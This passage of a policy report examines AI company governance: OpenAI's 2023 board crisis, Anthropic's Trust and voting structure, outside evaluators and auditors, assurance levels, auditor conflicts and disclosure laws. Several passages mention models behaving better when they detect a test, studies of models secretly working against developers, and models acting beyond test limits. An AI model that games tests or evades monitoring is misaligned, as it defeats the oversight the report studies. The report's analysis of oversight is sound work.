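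The testimony and WilmerHale's finding are compatible. The directors may have thought that no product then on sale was dangerous and still have doubted that they would hear about a dangerous one in time. The Mendocino Voice reports that McCauley increasingly doubted that the board was exercising meaningful oversight, and that she expected the stakes for AI safety to get "a lot higher".

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, after which the judge dismissed the case. The outcome was a clear legal victory for OpenAI, but it did not decide whether Altman had misled the board.

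### Why the dismissal failed

By November 2023, the directors had more to go on than their own experience of learning things late. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, had spent months collecting evidence of what he regarded as deception and poor management by Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Murati had reportedly sent the board memos criticising Altman's management.

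Employees saw none of this. The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples. Murati, whom the directors made interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification. The directors may have had good reasons to say little, such as protecting the executives who had complained or avoiding a lawsuit. But saying so little left staff with a sudden dismissal and no evidence to justify it. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

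More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. When Murati tried to bring Altman back, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The revolt continued, and within days Altman was chief executive again, with a new board.

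The staff had money at stake. Before the dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an employee expected to sell shares worth $1 million, and thought the sale was 90% likely to happen if Altman returned but only 20% likely if he didn't. His return would then have raised her expected proceeds by $700,000. This doesn't prove that she signed for the money. She may have liked Altman or thought the directors incompetent. Even if she agreed with the board, staying at OpenAI would have looked worse once most of her colleagues had signed, because she might have been left there without them.

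Microsoft's interests are easier to identify. It had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, supplied its computing power and used its models in its own products. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian account based on Forbes' reporting, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI staff who left. The offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible, though Murati also feared that researchers would go to Google DeepMind or xAI. It also protected Microsoft, which would keep its partner if the board gave in and could hire much of OpenAI's workforce if the board held out.

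Altman also stayed in touch with Murati, who was temporarily doing his job. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from those days in which he asked her whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

The directors' earlier difficulties came from a lack of information. They could not review a launch they did not know about or tell which of Altman's statements to believe. Their dismissal of Altman was reversed mainly because formal authority was not enough. They had the right to dismiss him and evidence that satisfied them, but they could not run the company without its staff and its supplier of computing power.

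A fuller explanation of the dismissal might have divided the staff, since some who signed the employees' letter would probably have taken specific examples seriously, but the behaviour of the best-informed people suggests that it would not have saved the decision. Sutskever had gathered much of the evidence and voted for the dismissal, yet he signed the letter and later voted for Altman's return. Murati had criticised Altman and still worked to reinstate him because, as she testified, OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both already had the information that the rest of the staff lacked, but the prospect of the company's collapse mattered more to them.

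The episode therefore fits poorly with an explanation based mostly on information, but it does support the explanation's fourth condition, that the person who can act must gain by acting. Once the staff had threatened to leave, a director who insisted on the dismissal could expect to destroy the company whose safety she was trying to protect.

### OpenAI's present board

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. At the end of 2024, the company dissolved her team, whose job was to think about the risks of highly capable AI. She left after finding no other position there that would let her do the work she wanted. Losing such a team can also matter to a board, because it leaves fewer people inside the company whose main job is to look for problems.

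Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, which makes the foundation less likely to overrule the company.

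Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and this committee in September 2026. He is a prominent AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and also advises the US government on technology. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano published a statement the day after joining, warning of a "meaningful risk" that AI would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

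Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can question the company's researchers in detail. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, so he can hear what its directors hear. His technical background and his access to information outside the foundation's own meetings put him in a better position than Toner and McCauley seem to have been in. At board meetings, though, he will mostly see what executives have chosen to present, and if they leave out a failed test, he has to know enough to ask about it.

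His statement does not suggest that he expects outsiders to take the board's word. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, but they divided control of their company differently. In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic says the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. They don't manage the business, but they can choose and remove a majority of its directors.

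When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, its prospectus described how the Trust's power relates to everyone else's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* covers the main voting terms, and a close reading of the prospectus on the blog thezvi adds the smaller share classes.

*Anthropic's share classes under the 2026 prospectus, as Financial Express and thezvi describe them*

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
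|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |
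| N | Amazon, Google and a public benefit fund | Nothing, though the shares become Class A when sold |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. That vote also applies to the election of directors the Trust does not choose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that neither the founders' voting power nor the Trust's depends on how much of the company they own, so Anthropic can issue more shares without diluting either.

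On thezvi's reading, the founders can also overrule the Trust itself if they act together with the employees. The original design gave this power to the stockholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

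AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies, objected that Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority had to be. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough shares to reach it. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The stockholders might not even have to use their power, because trustees who expected to be overruled could hold back.

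The prospectus eases part of this worry by showing that Amazon and Google hold shares without votes. But the founders and staff now seem to pose the same deterrent. Two of the founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, who also chairs the board. If the directors chosen by the Trust wanted to delay a model and the founders did not, the executives under supervision would be among those voting on whether to curb their supervisors. They would need the support of employees whose own work would be delayed.

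Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, who prevailed by threatening to resign. The financial motive may be weaker at Anthropic because the employees with the most votes are those who have promised the most shares to charity. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But donors may still want their donations to be worth as much as possible, and the founders' remaining 20% is substantial. Financial Express' *Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering* puts each founder's holding after the offering at about 3.2% of the Class A shares, in a company with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

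These terms determine who can overrule whom, but not what the trustees learn. Under Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Trust before releasing the model. This requirement gave the trustees information before a release, which OpenAI's directors did not get with ChatGPT. But the reports came from the company, and the five part-time trustees have no laboratory where they could repeat its tests.

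Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Drug companies have long experience of showing regulators that their products are safe, but neither man made his career in AI research. Thezvi similarly considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic chose to list its shares, normally requires such a committee to be independent, but exempts companies in which one holder elects a majority of the board.

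### Should directors answer to investors?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think OpenAI and Anthropic give too much power to people who do not answer to investors. Their paper, summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), uses Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then transferred rights to the products so that sales could continue, which meant that investors had lost money without the board achieving its aim.

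Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The dismissal put the investors' money at risk, and it also weakened the mission, because most of the directors who cared about it lost their seats and several well-known safety researchers later left. They regard Anthropic's original override as a "kill switch" that protects investors from such a board but makes the board less able to insist on safety. They wrote in May 2026, before the prospectus, which seems to give founders and employees most of the control over the switch.

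The comparison helps explain what happens to directors who act without allies, but it is a less convincing reason to make directors answer to investors. OpenAI's directors were formally insulated from shareholders but depended on staff and on Microsoft, so the episode shows what happens when insulation is incomplete. The stakes also differ, because a boycott over ice cream costs a parent company money, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people who own no shares and bought nothing. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, so its investors could lose far less than the total harm.

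That gap is the main argument for structures like Anthropic's. Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that its decisions at "key junctures" will have consequences far beyond the company, and that directors need incentives to weigh those consequences against stockholders' interests. A director whose seat depends on the share price has a reason to approve a profitable release even if it exposes the public to a small chance of disaster, while a director who is appointed by trustees and owns little of the company has less to lose by refusing.

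The argument for the founders' votes is different, because founders are neither disinterested nor independent of management. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes prevent outside investors from winning a general shareholder vote to force a faster release, and they spread power across seven people, while some companies leave it with one. But the seven have worked closely together for years and, according to the Straits Times, have stayed united since founding the company. A majority of them could outvote Dario Amodei if they thought he was hiding a danger, but they would first have to suspect a colleague they have trusted for most of their careers.

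## What outside evaluators and auditors can see, and who pays them

Directors who doubt what their executives tell them can bring in an outsider. This helps only if the outsider can see enough to reach its own conclusion and is not worse off for reporting it. Evaluators mostly test models, while auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "auditing" for work that draws on deep access to non-public information. They thought the field had barely begun by that definition.

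### What each kind of access can settle

With the simplest kind of access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a customer would. The evaluator can prove this way that a model has a dangerous ability, for example by getting it to write working attack code, but can gather only much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the public has ten million conversations a day with that model, it will misbehave in about 1,000 of them.

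The test conversations may also differ from real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the test's settings. Anderljung and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. An AI model may similarly behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody designed it to.

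An evaluator learns more from a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter is blocking it. The difference matters if the filter fails or someone steals the model. Some developers also let evaluators read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can include a remark that the task looks like a test.

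Evaluators can learn more if they have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can train the model a little more and see whether a suppressed ability returns, which helps show what someone who stole the model could do with it. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights.

Auditors need training records to settle claims about how a company made its model. METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model's training. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would also need compute accounting, or tracking what a company uses its chips for. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically hard, so auditors doing less thorough audits have to take the company's word.

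Testing cannot show whether a company follows its own safety framework. To check that, an auditor needs decision records, such as release checklists and minutes, and interviews with staff who can say whether people follow the written procedure. The auditor needs both because some meetings may not be minuted, and interviews depend on what staff remember and are willing to say.

Auditors can draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate evidence about one part of it, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". An auditor may approve the public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or approve a filter that engineers loosen the following week. A model that is safe in a chat window may be dangerous once the company connects it to other software. A company may also protect its product well but guard the model's weights badly.

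### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because of these limits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit justifies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

*The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues*

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of what an auditor may conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal information | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
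| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, decision records, interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The internals of all models, computing records, authority to examine anything | The company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion |
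| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, tests of hardware for tampering, unannounced inspections | The company respects an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |

The two lower levels are better at detecting mistakes than deceit. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence and can catch a company choosing its most favourable test results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. In the invented model release described earlier, an AAL-1 auditor might have discovered that the model helps amateurs break into hospital networks, but it would probably have taken an AAL-2 auditor to discover that the directors had seen only one slide about it.

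In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but that both might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company whose largest training run costs $1 billion, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal 0.1% of that cost. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a bigger market for audits, but its account of what each kind of audit can miss is unfavorable to the evaluators' own work.

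### What evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early versions as well as the final launch candidates. METR's report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. These evaluators had more access than most. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

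In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. According to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

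Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise these in public. In the announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic told its staff they could share information with METR much as they would with a colleague, except for a few categories.

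OpenAI followed in November with agreements that thezvi quotes at length. It described them as a first phase.

*Terms of some outside evaluations announced in October and November 2026*

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access like an employee's, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
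| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope. Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records. Two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run |
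| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks. Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes findings |

Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators has the task of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models, training and tests, and may well find dangerous faults, but they could do all this without learning how executives decide on a release. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform those decisions.

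Apollo has access to OpenAI staff, but it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. It may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction protects OpenAI against rumour, but it could also prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's true account of an undocumented meeting.

Employees may not want to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders cannot easily judge who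 is right, but the possibility that he is right might be enough to keep a cautious employee quiet.

METR has already used deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its report, published on 5 November, drew on interviews and internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of uncertainty. This work was separate from the embedded evaluations and began before them.

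Anthropic redacted much of the report. METR wrote that the redactions included some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The report therefore shows that an evaluator can publish an uncomfortable finding, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company's leaders rejected the finding.

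### When the audited company chooses and pays

Anderljung and colleagues say that for scrutiny to be independent, a developer must give up some control over four things: how scrutineers are chosen and paid, what questions they may ask, what access they get, and what happens to their results. A developer that controls access has what they call "de-facto veto power", even over an evaluator that takes no money from it.

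Money can create a conflict of interest even when nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each yearly audit of a developer and hopes for five more. If a harsh report lowers the chance that the developer will keep the auditor for those five years from 90% to 50%, the report costs the auditor an expected $400,000. If a soft report carries a 2% risk of a scandal that would cost the auditor $5 million, the expected loss is only $100,000. The auditor therefore expects to lose less money by writing a soft report, even though its fee for this year's audit is the same either way. Brundage and colleagues warn that making the fee independent of the findings is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access.

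An evaluator's other business with the client adds to the problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

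Nonprofit evaluators can avoid some of this by using their own money, and Anthropic has discussed pilots on those terms. These evaluators still need the developer to give them access. An evaluator known for its rare access to frontier models would lose much of its influence if a company stopped inviting it, so it has a reason to be tactful. It also has reasons to be blunt, since donors and other researchers would presumably lose interest in an evaluator that never found anything wrong.

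### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effect of changing who picks and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and randomly selected the other 233 for a new system.

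The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

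The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The researchers used standard deviations to combine pollutants measured in different units. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the reports. The researchers chose plants for the new system at random, so it is hard to attribute the difference to those plants being cleaner or more honest to begin with. But they changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the main result can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without back-checks.

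The Gujarat result is difficult to apply to AI in several ways. A second technician can check a pollution audit by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing the reading with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because they used different methods, and there is often no agreed limit. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If three auditors rotate at random among five developers, each will soon audit the same developer again and may want to stay on good terms with it.

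Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant that broke the limit, which probably explains why more honest reports led to less pollution. An embedded evaluator's report has no such power behind it unless a board or a government acts on it.

Back-checks and central payment seem easier than random assignment to apply to AI evaluations. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests if the developer had to give it the same access. This would catch careless or dishonest testing even if the evaluators disagreed about what the results meant. Interviews would be harder to check, since staff may tell the second team something different.

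### Who could choose the auditor instead

Proposals for outside evaluation and auditing of AI differ in how much control they take away from the developer. Some have been signed or enacted, but most leave the developer to hire the evaluator or auditor.

*Who controls the outside check under different arrangements*

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end the relationship | Who receives the findings |
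|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator itself | Either side | The developer, and the public after redactions |
| White House accord | The developer | No rule | No rule | A committee of the developer's board |
| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act bill | Typically the developer, from a licensed list | Typically the developer | The developer by switching, or the government by withdrawing the licence | Federal overseers |
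| Compulsory liability insurance | The developer chooses an insurer | The developer, through premiums | Either side, but the developer must stay insured | The insurer |
| The Gujarat experiment | Random draw | A central pool | Not the plant | The state regulator |

The White House accord is the weakest on how auditors are chosen. Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

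It also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that a firm might even review controls it had helped design. She runs an audit firm that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is valid. ITPro reports that OpenAI has since presented its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord does at least send findings beyond the chief executive, which would have helped the safety committee in the invented release.

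Other proposals give the state a role. Under one, the government would set safety goals and license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers.
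- A Connecticut law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- California's SB 813 offered developers a shield from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body that the attorney general had accredited. AI Frontiers writes that the bill failed in the 2026 session, though accounts of its fate differ.

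Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than an agency could and update their standards faster. AI Frontiers argues that developers would typically still choose and pay them. If five verifiers compete for a handful of rich clients, the most lenient may win the most work. If certification also gave developers legal protection, they would have more reason to choose a lenient verifier, because the certificate would be worth more to them even if the verifier hadn't checked carefully. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need something like Gujarat's back-checks to know when to do so.

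AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, called for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for a way to report their misconduct. A register could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it would not by itself change who hires auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. They suggest reviewing major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitoring filters and other settings automatically, because engineers can change these in a day.

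AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk must pay when an accident happens, so it has a financial reason to investigate properly. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early precedent from engineering. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices.

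Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage, and a careless insurer puts the risk at 0.1%. The insurer would charge about $1 million a year to cover expected claims of $10 million a year, and would attract customers from more careful insurers. It would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. The insurer also has no stake in damage above the policy limit, so insurance would probably work better for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

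A company could also limit its own power over its overseers. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend bodies with irrevocable funding and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post, has both features. Yoshino and Lemos report that it has issued more than 200 decisions binding on Meta and over 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% wholly or partly by the board's own count. A body with irrevocable funding doesn't have to fear losing its next contract. But a similar body for AI would still need access to models and records, whereas the Oversight Board mostly judges posts that it can read for itself.

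### Security, secrets and scarce auditors

Developers object to outside access on security grounds because it could lead to leaks or theft, and because the testing itself can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a test.

To meet the security objection, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises, on monitored devices, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. Companies negotiating a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, explores technical methods as well, using cryptography and special hardware to protect the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. The tests need protection because a developer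 that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and important for judging a risk, as with whatever speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Reuters, the parties have discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, which could protect secrets but would also discourage staff from speaking freely. Auditors could partly solve the problem by giving the full report to the board and a regulator and publishing a redacted one, as Brundage and colleagues propose. At the highest assurance levels, they would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, to discourage such refusals.

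The shortage of qualified auditors is the objection that is hardest to resolve quickly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, wrote that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in saying so, but independent critics also think there are too few auditors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replies that those banks get whole teams.

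Several safeguards for independence or secrecy would further reduce the supply of evaluators. Reuters reports that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their shares, because excluding everyone with a stake could leave too few people who understand the work.

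## What the law makes developers disclose

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, but a government can order the developer to hand over information. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that do so, though how much anyone learns from such a law depends on its terms.

### The terms of a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty has to specify at least six things:

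- The trigger, which may be an accident, a test result, the release of a model or a date in the calendar.
- The content, from a one-line notice to full test results.
- The recipient, such as the public, a government office, investors or other developers.
- The deadline.
- The redactions a company may make, and whether it has to explain them.
- The penalty for a late, missing or false report.

In the invented release described earlier, testers found on day 5 that a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and the company released the model on day 30. If the law required disclosure only after an actual break-in, the regulator might never hear of the finding. If it required disclosure at release, she would hear on day 30. If it required disclosure within 15 days of the test result, she would hear by day 20 and could still ask the company to delay the release. But the company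 might redact the finding as a security risk. And if a delay would cost $10 million and the largest possible fine was $1 million, a company that cared only about money would stay silent even if it expected the regulator to find out.

### Three proposals about who should tell whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out early versions of several ideas that are now law. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. The paper starts from the gap between what developers know and what governments know. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database record harm that AI products have already done, but not near misses or dangers that a developer has found in testing. Kolt and colleagues expected reports on these to make people more aware of the risks, give developers a reason to manage them better, and help policymakers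 write better rules.

The proposal's main idea was to match the information to the recipient. Developers would describe their current and upcoming training runs only to government, because competitors could exploit the details. They would share risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards more widely, with government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own.

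This reciprocity gives developers something in return for disclosing. But a developer could join, read everyone else's reports and contribute only its least embarrassing findings. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that their categories overlap, since a technique that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. They thought a government office would need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence to use the reports, and that governments would have to build this combination.

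In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to deploy their most advanced AI systems internally first, and never to release some of them. A system that speeds up a company's own research is especially valuable while competitors don't know about it, so the company may prefer to keep it private. If the company publishes a system card only at public release, outsiders get it after the system is already in use, or never.

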